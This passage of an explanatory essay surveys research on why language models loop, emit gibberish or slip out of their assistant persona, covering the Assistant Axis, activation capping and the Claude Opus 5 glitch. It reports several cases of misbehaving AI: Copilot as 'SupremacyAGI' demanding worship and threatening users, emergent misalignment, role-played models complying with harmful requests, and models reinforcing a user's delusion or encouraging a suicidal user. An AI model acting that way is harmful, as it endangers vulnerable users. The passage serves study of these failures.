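Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer on the five-branch task. Under greedy decoding, it reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random and following it. The model almost never looped when the branches were shorter and the correct one was easier to learn.

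They found a second mechanism that does not require a hard choice. In this version, the training examples showed a random choice among the five branches and, after a wrong turn, a return to the junction and another choice. The model learned almost the right probabilities, but its small errors persisted. In 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, it ranked the same branch first. Greedy decoding therefore kept returning to branches that had already failed, and the model found the goal only 44% of the time. Adding a little randomness to the decoding raised this to about 99%. Copying its own earlier choice does not alone explain the model's persistent ranking, because the second-ranked branch also stayed the same in 60% of cases, and greedy decoding never chooses that branch.

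Real loops show similar signs. The small OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of the hardest contest problems and 13% of the easiest. In one problem about pairing letters into words, it counted the pairings correctly and then kept restating how a word is formed. The researchers gave the teacher model the text up to just before the final loop, and it made substantial progress using greedy decoding. Both models had the same context and chose tokens the same way, so the difference must lie in what each had learned.

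### Circling before the words repeat

A loop often starts before any sentence repeats. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, including long division to hundreds of digits, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. They grouped a model's sentences by internal state, so that sentences with similar meanings usually fell into the same group. In the cases they traced, the model began to cycle through the same few groups while its wording still varied. Exact repetition came later, often just after the model wrote that it could not solve the problem but might try again.

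A simple classifier that monitored these states raised an alarm before exact repetition in 64% to 76% of loops, depending on the model. On average, the warning came 37 to 51 sentences early. The finding is useful for research, but the classifier also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of runs that never looped, which would make it irritating to use as a safety device.

Once the words repeat, attention helps keep the loop going. The models that Duan and colleagues examined attended mostly to the attention sinks at the start and to the most recent tokens. When the recent tokens are all repetitions, more attention goes to them, the next repetition becomes more probable, and the model's states in successive cycles become almost identical. Pipis and colleagues produced this growing certainty in their small model by making just one training example in a thousand an endless loop.

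Pipis's team found that larger models loop less, while Duan's team reports no significant relation between looping and model size. Some of this disagreement probably comes from counting loops that repeat digits together with loops that repeat statements. Results for two families of reasoning models show the difference between these two kinds of loop.

| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops | Total |
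|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 17% | 45% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 19% | 37% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 14% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen3 32B | 26% | 4% | 31% |

In both families, larger models produce fewer statement loops but not fewer digit loops. In Qwen3, digit loops become more common with size, which hides the decline in statement loops. The loops that Pipis's team describes on contest problems are mostly restated facts and repeated attempts, so the two sets of results may be compatible.

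Statement loops are also rare in base models. The base version of Qwen3 8B had them in 1.7% of answers, compared with 10.4% for the reasoning model. The later training that taught the model to reconsider its work seems to have made these loops more common, so they are hard to explain as a return to the base model's behavior. Digit loops were about equally common in both versions.

### Repairing the loops

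If loops are a separate fault, it should be possible to remove them and keep everything else. The least invasive repair changes how the software chooses tokens, without changing the model. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) borrows an idea from file compression, where a program shortens a text by replacing a repeated passage with a pointer to the earlier copy. At each step, the method calculates how much each possible next token would add to the length of the compressed text, and raises the token's score by a fraction of that amount. A token that extends a repeated passage adds almost nothing, so its score rises less than the others' and it becomes less likely to be chosen.

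With this change, two reasoning models running at temperature 0 produced practically no loops, and their scores on science and mathematics tests stayed the same. The standard *repetition penalty*, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared, left loops in up to about 4% of answers. Because the new method penalizes repetition, it may interfere with tasks that require it, and Ginart and colleagues give the example of a request to repeat the letter "a" 100 times.

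The company Liquid AI went further and retrained the model, a process it described in July 2026 in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*. The company first collected answers in which a passage of at least 60 characters appeared four or more times. Its software found the token that started the first repeat, often an ordinary word such as "the", "So" or "Wait", and listed up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions. Training then made the alternatives more likely at that position while barely changing the model's other probabilities. The loop rate of Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding fell from 22.9% to 1%, and its scores on other tests rose. Liquid AI points out that the training examples contained no new mathematics or code, so the model must have been failing on problems it could already solve.

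That strongly supports the malfunction view, but a later test complicates it. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied Liquid AI's procedure to the same model and tested it on 400 new prompts. The loops disappeared, and the number of answers that ended naturally rose from 95 to 189. But of the 181 answers that had looped before, 113 still ran until they reached the length limit. The repair let many answers finish, but in many others the loop had hidden the fact that the model was not making progress.

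The same team tried to remove loops from Google's Gemma 4 models by editing individual neurons. These models sometimes fail when producing a long list of facts. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got the first 47 mostly right and then gave "Volans" for all the rest. Reversing the effect of one neuron stopped all 13 loops in the 128 runs that the team had used to find that neuron. But on new prompts and random seeds, the same edit only reduced the loops from 6 to 4 in 96 runs.

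The team's preferred edits to four Gemma models changed anywhere from two neurons to over a thousand, and cut loops on new runs from 46 to 12 out of 384. But in one of the models, random edits of the same size worked about as well. Repeated attempts to locate the neurons behind a loop also gave very different rankings, even for the same prompt. The evidence for a single faulty part is therefore much weaker for loops than for attention sinks.

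When the two larger models had more room to write, they often corrected themselves endlessly instead of repeating the same text exactly. One spent thousands of tokens on the title of a single episode of *The Wire*, wrote that it was looping and started over. Lazaridis and colleagues comment that suppressing repetition "cannot supply a missing fact". The apparent mechanical fault came partly from a gap in the model's knowledge combined with a learned habit of checking, and the edit removed only the repetition.

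### Faults in the service

Sometimes the model has little to do with the failure. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to give many users rambling, nonsensical answers. In its incident report, OpenAI traced the problem to a software update that made some of its graphics processors miscalculate at the step where the system chooses tokens. This is the clearest case for the malfunction view, because the learned model had not changed and the answers became normal again once OpenAI corrected the calculation.

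Grok, xAI's chatbot, had a similar episode in August 2026. According to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026), one user asked for a PDF and received several paragraphs of unconnected words, including "planets can practical and often cheese". The reports began on 19 August and came from the Grok Lite website, with none from Grok accounts on X. TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault. An AI-written summary in the OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) describes the fault as resolved.

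The cause of Grok's breakdown is less clear than that of ChatGPT's. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* reports that the Grok account called the output a "rare temporary generation glitch" in reply to a user's complaint, though The American Bazaar attributes the words to xAI. The Gizmodo article also notes that a chatbot is a poor authority on its own failures. The fault affected only one product, which suggests a problem with how xAI was running the model. The text resembles what a model produces at a very high temperature, but a wrong setting, a corrupted model file or a calculation error could each produce similar text.

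As these incidents show, someone who sees only the text of a single strange output cannot tell whether it came from a service fault or a tendency of the model. To find out, one can run the same model on other hardware or software with the same input and settings, and if the behaviour disappears, the service caused it.

### What a cause leaves unexplained

The main reply to the malfunction view is that the cause of a failure does not explain the content that follows. An attention sink may explain why a model loses the instruction to repeat a word, but not why ChatGPT then recited a poem or a website's terms of service. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism by which sinks lead to leaked training data "remains unclear". In one of their examples, the base model Pythia received 50 repetitions of "as" and wrote a coherent explanation of 3D printing, close in substance to a web page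 in its training data. Nothing about the word "as" or the sink neurons explains that topic. Some loops also contain what reads as distress, which the mechanism that sustains a loop does not explain, since it would sustain a cheerful sentence equally well.

The reply is strongest for reasoning loops, because the explanation for them involves what the model has learned to do. Liquid AI attributes loops partly to words such as "Wait" that training has made too likely, so that the model falls back on them when it is uncertain. This is a disposition in the ordinary sense, since the model typically responds to uncertainty about the next step by starting the same check again. It also affects normal work, as these models loop on ordinary mathematics problems. Looping is a malfunction, but that doesn't mean we can learn nothing about the model from it.

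The reply is much weaker for service faults. If a processor returns wrong numbers, the model still outputs words from its vocabulary, but their order reflects the error more than anything the model learned. Attention sinks fall between these cases. The fault is mechanical, but the model still works well enough afterwards to write a paragraph about 3D printing, which must come from its training.

However, content that comes from training need not reveal a model's character, because a fault can produce content that the model has no tendency to favor. To show that the content does reveal character, one would need to find that it is stable, for example that a model returns to the same themes whether a long repetition, a high temperature or a missing prompt caused the breakdown. If breakdown is only a malfunction, the content should vary with the fault.

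In the published comparison, the patch for attention sinks hardly changed the model's scores on knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that the fault is separate from its abilities. Those scores are little evidence about its values or manner, but the patch could be used to test these too. If a patched chat model gave the same answers to questions about ethics, refused the same requests and kept the same tone, the mechanism that produces the divergence would have no visible role in the model's ordinary character. That result still wouldn't explain where the recited text and the odd voices come from.

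## The view that the model has slipped into another character

A third view tries to explain the odd voices that attention sinks leave unexplained. A base model can write as a pirate or a tax lawyer as readily as a helpful assistant, and on this view post-training makes the assistant the default without deleting the other characters. When the input lacks the usual cues, chiefly the chat template and a question to answer, the default weakens and the model may write as another character. Emma's odd voice would then be one of the characters the base model could already write.

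A character can also take over when nothing has broken down. Understanding AI recounts that in February 2024, users of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot called it "SupremacyAGI" in a question and complained of having to worship it. Copilot took up the role, demanded worship and threatened people who refused. The question had supplied a character with a name and an attitude. But a page of one repeated word describes no character, so the view has to explain how such odd input selects one.

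### From simulators to persona selection

Two pseudonymous writers developed the idea before AI companies took it up. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), Janus argued that a model like GPT-3 is best understood as a simulator, and that any goals in its output belong to the characters it simulates. nostalgebraist's *the void* (2025) applied this to chatbots. It argued that the first chatbots had to play a kind of AI assistant that hardly existed in their training text, so the character was left largely undefined, which is the "void" of the title. If that is right, it would help explain why models slip out of the character.

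*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gave the idea its current name and set out the evidence for it. The three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and don't claim the idea is new. They argue that a model learns during pre-training to simulate many *personas*, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines its picture of one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. If so, the Assistant's traits should largely predict what the chatbot does.

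The best evidence for this view comes from training rather than from breakdowns. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to say they wanted to harm people in unrelated conversations, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. These results make sense if each training example changes what the model infers about the speaker. Someone who slips flaws into code is more likely than most people to be malicious, and someone who uses the old bird names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century. The harmful effect disappears if the training examples include a request for insecure code, since doing what someone asked is not a sign of malice.

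*Whether, Not Which* (2026) supports a narrower part of the theory. It found that a simple classifier could detect emotion in the internal states of base models as accurately as in those of post-trained ones, so post-training did not create those representations. The raw material for other characters is therefore probably present before post-training, but this finding does not show that odd input brings out one of those characters.

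### Whether anything beyond the character has aims

The theory leaves open whether the network has aims apart from those of its characters, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of answers. One extreme is the popular image of the network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster that wears the Assistant as a mask. The shoggoth has its own aims and might drop the mask in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no aims of its own. In a middle position, the network may have a *router*, a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. If training rewarded a chatbot for keeping users engaged, the router could learn to switch to whichever character held a user's attention. The chatbot would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters had that goal.

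Shoggoth views treat the assistant as a mask over a model that may have goals of its own. The mask would be most likely to slip when the model breaks down or runs outside its usual format. But without the chat template, Anthropic's models mostly behave like text predictors. When asked for a poem about cats this way, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rest of a data file in which the request might have appeared. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against the stronger shoggoth views, because the model showed no more sign of separate goals than a base model does.

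A coin-flip experiment complicates this view. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised the model a harmless task on one outcome and a very harmful one on the other, and ended it just before the result. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with its preferred outcome 88% of the time and with the other 1% of the time. The same pattern held over many versions, while the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences thus affected the user's text. This could mean that the network itself has aims, or only that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes. The researchers don't think their observations settle the matter.

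### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, represent characters internally. They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, which ranged from consultant and jester to ghost and leviathan. Each model answered 240 questions under each instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role, and another language model judged whether the answers were in character. For each role with enough in-character answers, the researchers averaged the model's internal states over those answers. The result is a *role vector*, a long list of numbers that represents the model playing that role.

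The researchers then looked for the main patterns of difference among the role vectors. The largest was nearly the same in all three models, with reviewers and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 set by the two most extreme roles, the default Assistant was only 0.03 from one end, but it was near the middle of the other main patterns. These models therefore seem to distinguish characters mainly by their resemblance to the Assistant, at least among the roles on this list.

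To measure that resemblance directly, Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* as

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i,$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the model's average internal state when it answers as itself, and the $r_i$ are the vectors for the $n$ roles it fully adopted. The *projection* of an internal state $h$ onto this axis, written $\langle h, v\rangle$, is a single number that is high when the model is acting like the Assistant and low when it is not.

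A number that tracks behaviour might only be a by-product of it, so the researchers also changed the number to see whether behaviour changed. They told the models to play roles such as economist or debugger, then asked them who they were. Normally the models identified themselves as AI. When the researchers pushed the internal states away from the Assistant end of the axis, Qwen gave its birthplace as São Paulo, Gemma tended to take on nonhuman identities, and Llama split about evenly between human and nonhuman ones. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose. The axis therefore partly controls whether a model stays in its default character.

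Much of the axis exists before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained models and applied it to the matching base models while those models completed sentences such as "My job is to". Pushing the base models toward the Assistant end produced completions with more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. The Assistant appears to be built from helpful human characters that the base model had already learned, as the persona selection model predicts.

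*Many Are My Names* (2026) later built a similar direction between the Assistant and other personas, but used it only as a measuring instrument, without claiming it was the one correct axis. This caution seems right, since Lu and colleagues themselves doubt that a single line captures everything about the Assistant.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave the Assistant persona without being told to. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion of AI. Other language models played the users. In coding and writing, the three models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's normal range, though *ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift in long coding sessions. In therapy and philosophy, the projection fell much further in all three models, whichever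 language model played the user.

The messages that caused the lowest readings asked the model to reflect on its own workings or describe its experiences, confided something painful, or asked for writing in a particular voice. One read, "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out". Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the reading high. Conversations between two copies of a model may be especially prone to drift if neither copy gives the other a task like these.

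A response's position on the axis depends mainly on what the user has just written. The meaning of the user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous response. The term "drift", which implies that a model gradually loses a character, therefore fits the data only partly. Responses can still move along the axis over many turns, because each message responds to the last, but the model may be following the user more than it is changing on its own.

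A model can also return to the Assistant character. In one test, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of illegal stock tips. Its reading dropped, and it complied with unethical requests every time. After the user asked several ordinary questions about investing, the reading returned to the Assistant's range, and Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs. If breakdowns are slips of the same kind, an ordinary question should usually end them.

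A model that leaves the Assistant persona can give harmful answers, but doesn't always do so. Lu and colleagues put Qwen in 2,750 starting positions by giving it a role and an unrelated question, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. Qwen rarely gave harmful answers when it started near the Assistant persona. Farther away, the rate depended on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon. Overall, the correlation between distance from the Assistant and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation.

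### Activation capping

If low readings allow bad behaviour, one remedy is to stop the reading from falling. *Activation capping* does this at chosen layers by replacing each internal state $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest reading allowed. Suppose that an internal state has only two numbers, that the axis points along the first, and that $\tau$ is 5. The state $(2, 7)$ has a reading of 2, which is 3 too low, so the formula adds 3 and gives $(5, 7)$. The state $(8, 7)$ is already above the limit and stays as it is. Despite its name, the method works as a floor under assistant-likeness, and it leaves everything unrelated to the axis alone.

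Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts, each combining a harmful question with an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. Without capping, such prompts had produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, while similar questions asked without the instruction did so at most 4.5% of the time. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of readings from a large sample of default and role-play answers. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, and the models did no worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. Roughly three in ten of these prompts would still work.

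Replaying conversations with the cap in place gave similar results. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." The capped model responded cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion. In another, the uncapped Llama encouraged a user who hinted at suicide, while the capped version recognised the signs of serious distress.

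These results support the idea that some bad behaviour comes from a change of character, because holding the character steady reduces it. However, they come from conversations between simulated users and mid-sized models without reasoning training. The models also wrote fluently throughout, so the results don't cover breakdowns in which the text becomes incoherent.

### The Claude Opus 5 glitch

On 27 July 2026, users on X noticed that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had just released, responded oddly to messages that seemed to introduce more text and then stopped. The model often supplied the missing text itself instead of asking for it, sometimes by writing the rest of the user's message. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, did the same.

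The most systematic test came from a hobby blog, Austin's Nerdy Things. *I sent Claude Opus 5...* (2026) describes 649 requests sent through Amazon's cloud service and 720 sent directly to Anthropic's. Opus 5 ran the tests and drafted the analysis, and a model from OpenAI checked the statistics. Certain formatting marks that normally introduce or divide parts of a document triggered the effect when nothing followed them, while similar-looking marks without that function did not. Responses to ten identical messages ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens.

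Some responses started mid-word, which suggested that part of Claude's hidden template had leaked. To check, the blogger sent a file header that broke off partway. The model continued from the last word typed, which a fixed template could not have done. When ordinary prose broke off mid-word, the model pointed out in all 12 trials that the message seemed incomplete. It apparently treated the header as an unfinished document and the prose as an unfinished message.

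With no background instructions, Opus 5 wrote documents in 7 to 10 of every 12 trials. When told that it was a helpful assistant, it still wrote them in 9 of 12. When told that it was Claude and was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it wrote none in 24. Naming the character was not enough, and the instructions seem to have needed to say that the model was in a conversation. This suggests that the glitch began as a mistake about what kind of text the model was writing, and that any change of character followed from that.

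Conversely, the model could mistake its own writing for a user's message. In one response, it invented a user's story about making mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother, broke it off mid-sentence, and then replied as if it had just received the story, giving the imaginary user advice about the dough.

### What Nicholls saw

*What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) is a much more personal record. Luke Nicholls, a researcher trained in social psychology who studies delusions associated with AI, describes several hundred outputs collected over a few days. The first attempt produced an ordinary request for the missing text. The second produced an accurate short biography of Nicholls's late father, a science fiction critic.

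After that, the outputs included mathematics, short stories, poems and invented emails. One was a rejection letter from *The Lancet Psychiatry* for a study Nicholls had never done. In many, the model wrote as "Luke", often a manic Luke who had stopped sleeping and believed that a research paper described its own author. Delusion was the most common theme, followed by AI consciousness. In one output the model insisted that Claude was conscious, and in another, which began with the same words, it called Claude "the most convincing empty room ever built".

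The speaker could change partway through an output. One output described an overdose in Luke's voice and then switched to Claude, who begged Luke to wake someone or call an ambulance. Many of the most alarming passages ended with the speaker disowning the text, for instance with Luke explaining that it came from a novel in progress. When Nicholls later asked the model about an output, it insisted that Nicholls had written the text.

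This is one person's uncontrolled record, and the method shaped what it contains. Claude's saved memory gave the model a summary of Nicholls's life and work, so the outputs unsurprisingly dwelt on delusions and a user called Luke. Many prompts also opened a block of private reasoning and began a sentence about what Claude is, which invites confessions. Nicholls does not report how often each theme appeared and chose the examples partly for their interest. The record shows what the model could produce but gives little idea of how often an ordinary user would have seen anything similar.

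Other people's results were uneven too. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter got the effect about 70% of the time, while another failed in over 30 attempts on Claude's website and succeeded only through Anthropic's service for programmers. From 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5 and suspected a patch. Anthropic had not commented publicly when the essay appeared.

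### Leaked data, a base model or many characters

Nicholls considers it extremely unlikely that these outputs were other people's private messages, as some users thought, because they contained Claude's favourite words, such as "genuinely" and "load-bearing", and details of Nicholls's own life. A model can produce such messages without a leak, because post-training includes countless user messages, from which it can learn to write new ones in the same style. When Barbero and colleagues started open models with an empty user turn, the models also made up questions, many of them close in meaning to their post-training data.

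A second reading, put forward in the LessWrong post that started the discussion, is that the glitch turned Claude back into a base model, but the glitch is better described as a post-trained model continuing a document. Like a base model, Claude continued text, wrote both sides of conversations and produced a proof or a story if the unfinished message led into one. But Claude's pet phrases appeared even in the invented users' messages, and a base model would be unlikely to write strangers' messages in Claude's style. The outputs also often dealt with mental illness, flattery and attempts to jailbreak Claude. One commenter took this as a sign that safety training was affecting the outputs, though another replied that people are more likely to post such outputs than mundane ones like recipes. In the coin-flip experiment, too, traits of the Assistant appeared in text that the user was supposed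 to have written.

Nicholls thinks the model was moving freely among characters normally hidden behind the Claude persona. Nicholls argues that it did not reveal a hidden Claude with stable wishes, because its confessions contradicted one another. This is a strong argument against treating a single eerie output as the truth about the model. But "freely" overstates it, because saved memory supplied much of the cast and plot, and when Claude appeared as itself in Nicholls's outputs, it never gave in to the invented users' requests for dangerous help. Nicholls still rejects the blog's conclusion that Claude's safety training stayed intact, because the model also wrote disturbing scenes that the usual persona would have avoided.

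### The missing measurement

If odd input weakens the model's selection of the Assistant character, the reading on the Assistant Axis should fall when a model breaks down. The main experiments of Lu and colleagues include neither long repetition nor high temperature, and there is no known published measurement of the axis in either condition. The closest result is in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), which traced a model's internal states as it fell into repetition loops. In six examples, the states took different routes toward the same region. In several, they began to move while the model was first writing the passage it would later repeat, so the internal change can come before the visible one. These results do not show how close that region is to the Assistant.

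Even a low reading might not mean that the model had changed character, because gibberish is unlike an assistant's prose whichever character writes it. In ordinary chat, the patterns that distinguish personas account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in internal states, and much of the rest probably reflects content and grammar. If the reading fell while the model was still repeating its word, that would suggest that the change of character came first. If it fell only after the first odd words, the text itself might have caused the fall.

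Capping would be a more direct test, and the second and third views predict opposite results. If divergence is a slip out of character, holding the reading at its normal level should keep the model repeating or make it stop politely. If an attention sink causes the divergence, the capped model should still diverge, and only the patch that Yona and colleagues designed should prevent it.

### Which character appears

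The view would be much more useful if it predicted which character takes over. The axis can't do this, because it measures distance from the Assistant and gives an angel and a demon similar readings. The same push produced mostly human characters in Qwen and nonhuman ones in Gemma. Severe breakdowns don't always produce mystics either. A mystical speaker appeared in two of the three models under the strongest push, but when ChatGPT broke down, it produced a website's terms of service.

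Part of the difficulty is that "character" can mean almost anything. Every text has an implied author, so in the broadest sense any output is the work of some character. Marks and colleagues avoid this by allowing that sometimes no character is speaking. They describe ChatGPT's divergence as the Assistant persona "breaking down" and the network going back to generating plausible text, which puts the best-known breakdown closer to the first view than to the third. They treat some other failures, such as wrong answers to simple sums, as the Assistant badly performed. Each explanation is reasonable, but the theory is hard to refute if its proponents can choose among them after seeing the output. Emergent misalignment now looks like strong support for persona selection, but according to Understanding AI, few if any of the safety researchers surveyed beforehand predicted it.

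A stricter definition would require a character to have lasting traits. One could test for these by asking the model for its name and opinions while it is still behaving oddly, then checking whether its answers stay consistent over several turns and match those in other runs. SupremacyAGI would probably have passed, since it kept its name and its threats when users objected. The characters in the glitch did much worse, at least for Nicholls, because they contradicted one another between runs, and after a follow-up question the model answered as Claude again and denied having written anything.

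Context was a better guide. Someone who had read Claude's saved notes on Nicholls could have guessed that a researcher named Luke and the topic of delusions would come up. This fits the idea that cues select a character, but it does not favour the persona view over the base-model reading, because a plain text predictor would use the same cues.

Context cannot explain everything, however. In the tests by Austin's Nerdy Things, which used no saved memory, about 9% of an early batch of 160 responses mentioned mapmaking in their first line. When the blogger sent unfinished titles about a mapmaker, the model completed them with a word for something absent or unmade, such as "Vanished" or "Unwritten", in 10 of 12 cases. It did so in 4 of 24 cases for a blacksmith and never for a cobbler. A bare formatting mark has nothing to do with mapmakers, and the persona selection model gives no reason to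 expect one, so the mapmaker looks more like a habit of this particular model.

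## The view that breakdown shows habits particular to each model

Claude Opus 5's mapmakers are a small example of what the fourth view predicts. Whatever starts a breakdown, the words that follow still come from the model's own probabilities, which differ from one model to the next. Two models given the same odd input should therefore go wrong in different ways, and each should do so in much the same way every time. If that is right, the output carries information about the model even when the cause is as ordinary as an attention sink. Someone can hold this view without claiming that a breakdown exposes anything hidden.

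### Sixteen models with nothing to talk about

The largest collection of evidence comes from Yongchan Kwon and James Zou, in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*. They tested 16 open models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. All had been through post-training, but Kwon and Zou ran them without a chat template. Each text began with one of 36 openings that named no topic, such as "Actually,", "Let's break this down." or a lone question mark. Each model wrote 16,000 continuations of up to 4,096 tokens at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, for a total of 256,000.

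A GPT-OSS model then labelled each text by topic. Since GPT-OSS was also one of the families being tested, Kwon and Zou had models from Google and Anthropic relabel about an eighth of the texts, and the main differences between families remained.

Most of the texts were coherent, and their subjects ranged from cooking to archaeology. Over half of GPT-OSS's output was programming (27.1%) or mathematics (24.6%), while the two together made up 22.7% of Qwen's and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama leaned towards literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of its texts, compared with 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama and almost none for GPT-OSS. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

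Kwon and Zou cut off each text where it began to degenerate, then counted topics. These preferences therefore describe what the models wrote while still coherent, and the evidence about breakdown comes from the parts that were cut.

### What each family repeats

Kwon and Zou counted a passage as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred at least five times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5% of the text. By this definition, Qwen's texts degenerated more than five times as often as DeepSeek's. In more than 96% of cases the repetition continued until the text reached the length limit.

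The families also differed in what they repeated. The last column of the table gives the share of degenerate texts that contained stock courtesies such as "let me know" or "best regards".

| Family | Topics that stood out | Average length of repeated phrase | Degenerate texts with courtesies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Programming, mathematics | 42 characters | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek | Religion | 143 characters | 0.6% |
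| Llama | Literature, psychology, philosophy | 218 characters | 14.6% |
| Qwen | Multiple-choice exams | 250 characters | 27.8% |

GPT-OSS's phrases were short because many were only formatting. Three fragments accounted for 59.5% of everything it repeated, the most common being an empty code block. Qwen and GPT-OSS produced courtesies about equally often, but Qwen added emojis in 66% of those texts and GPT-OSS never did. About 9% of Qwen's degenerate texts contained Chinese, a much higher share than in any other family.

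Llama sometimes repeated invitations to follow a person on social media, with links. Kwon and Zou searched for social accounts and email addresses and found them at rates of 0.78% for Llama and 0.35% for Qwen. Many of the links were invalid, but one Llama text included Facebook and Instagram addresses that led to real personal accounts in January 2026. Llama had probably memorised these addresses, since a model is unlikely to invent two working links for the same person.

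Kwon and Zou trained a simple classifier to guess the source of a single text. It identified the right family 80.4% of the time, compared with about 44% for always guessing Qwen, the family of 7 of the 16 models. It identified the individual model only 49.6% of the time, mostly confusing closely related models of different sizes. The two GPT-OSS models had almost the same mix of topics, although one is six times as large as the other. These habits therefore seem to belong to families more than to single models. The classifier was given the texts with the degenerate parts removed, so nobody yet knows how well the repetition alone would identify a model.

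### Where conversations between copies end

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such habits in debates. Two copies of a model debated one of 20 topics, such as school uniforms or the death penalty, for 20 turns, one arguing for and the other against. Seven models took part in the full experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in shorter debates with itself. The researchers turned every message into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so the remainder mostly reflected manner rather than subject. On a two-dimensional map of these embeddings, the debates started in one region and then separated by model.

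To put a number on the separation, Ko and Geiping compared each model's final messages with those of its nearest neighbour. Let $W(A)$ be the average squared distance of model $A$'s endings from their own centre $\mu_A$, and let $d^2(A,B)$ be the average squared distance between an ending of $A$ and an ending of $B$. The separation score is

$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \neq A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}.$$

The scores ran from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 to mean that a model's endings are separate from everyone else's. But the score can't fall below 1, because

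$$d^2(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2.$$

Two models with identical endings would score 2, because two endings picked at random from the same model are on average $2W(A)$ apart in squared distance. That makes 2 the fairer threshold. Gemini Flash, Qwen 3.5 (2.39) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2.31) score above it, and GPT-4o mini (2.05) is close to it. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1 and Nemotron score below it. For each of these four, Gemini Flash's endings were on average closer to the model's centre than its own endings were. The scores therefore don't show that every model's conversations end closer to one another than to any other model's.

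Other results in the paper are better evidence. A *silhouette score*, which runs from −1 to 1, compares how close each ending is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. Grouping the endings by model gave 0.066, which is weak, but random relabelling would produce a score that high less than once in a thousand tries. Grouping by topic gave a slightly negative score, though subtracting the topic averages beforehand made that likely. Ko and Geiping also repeated some debates with three random seeds and got similar endings each time. The endings still grouped by model when both copies had a neutral role, so the assigned sides did not create the pattern.

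Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with seven models, most of them not in the earlier test. Each model held five 60-message conversations with a copy of itself, with no set topic. The endings again grouped by model, with some overlap.

Some of these endings are not breakdowns. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models came to reuse most of their wording from one turn to the next. GPT-4o mini ended up exchanging compliments, and Nemotron repeated slogans word for word. Claude Haiku and Grok reused far less, and Claude Haiku mainly commented on the conversation.

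### How one model pulls another

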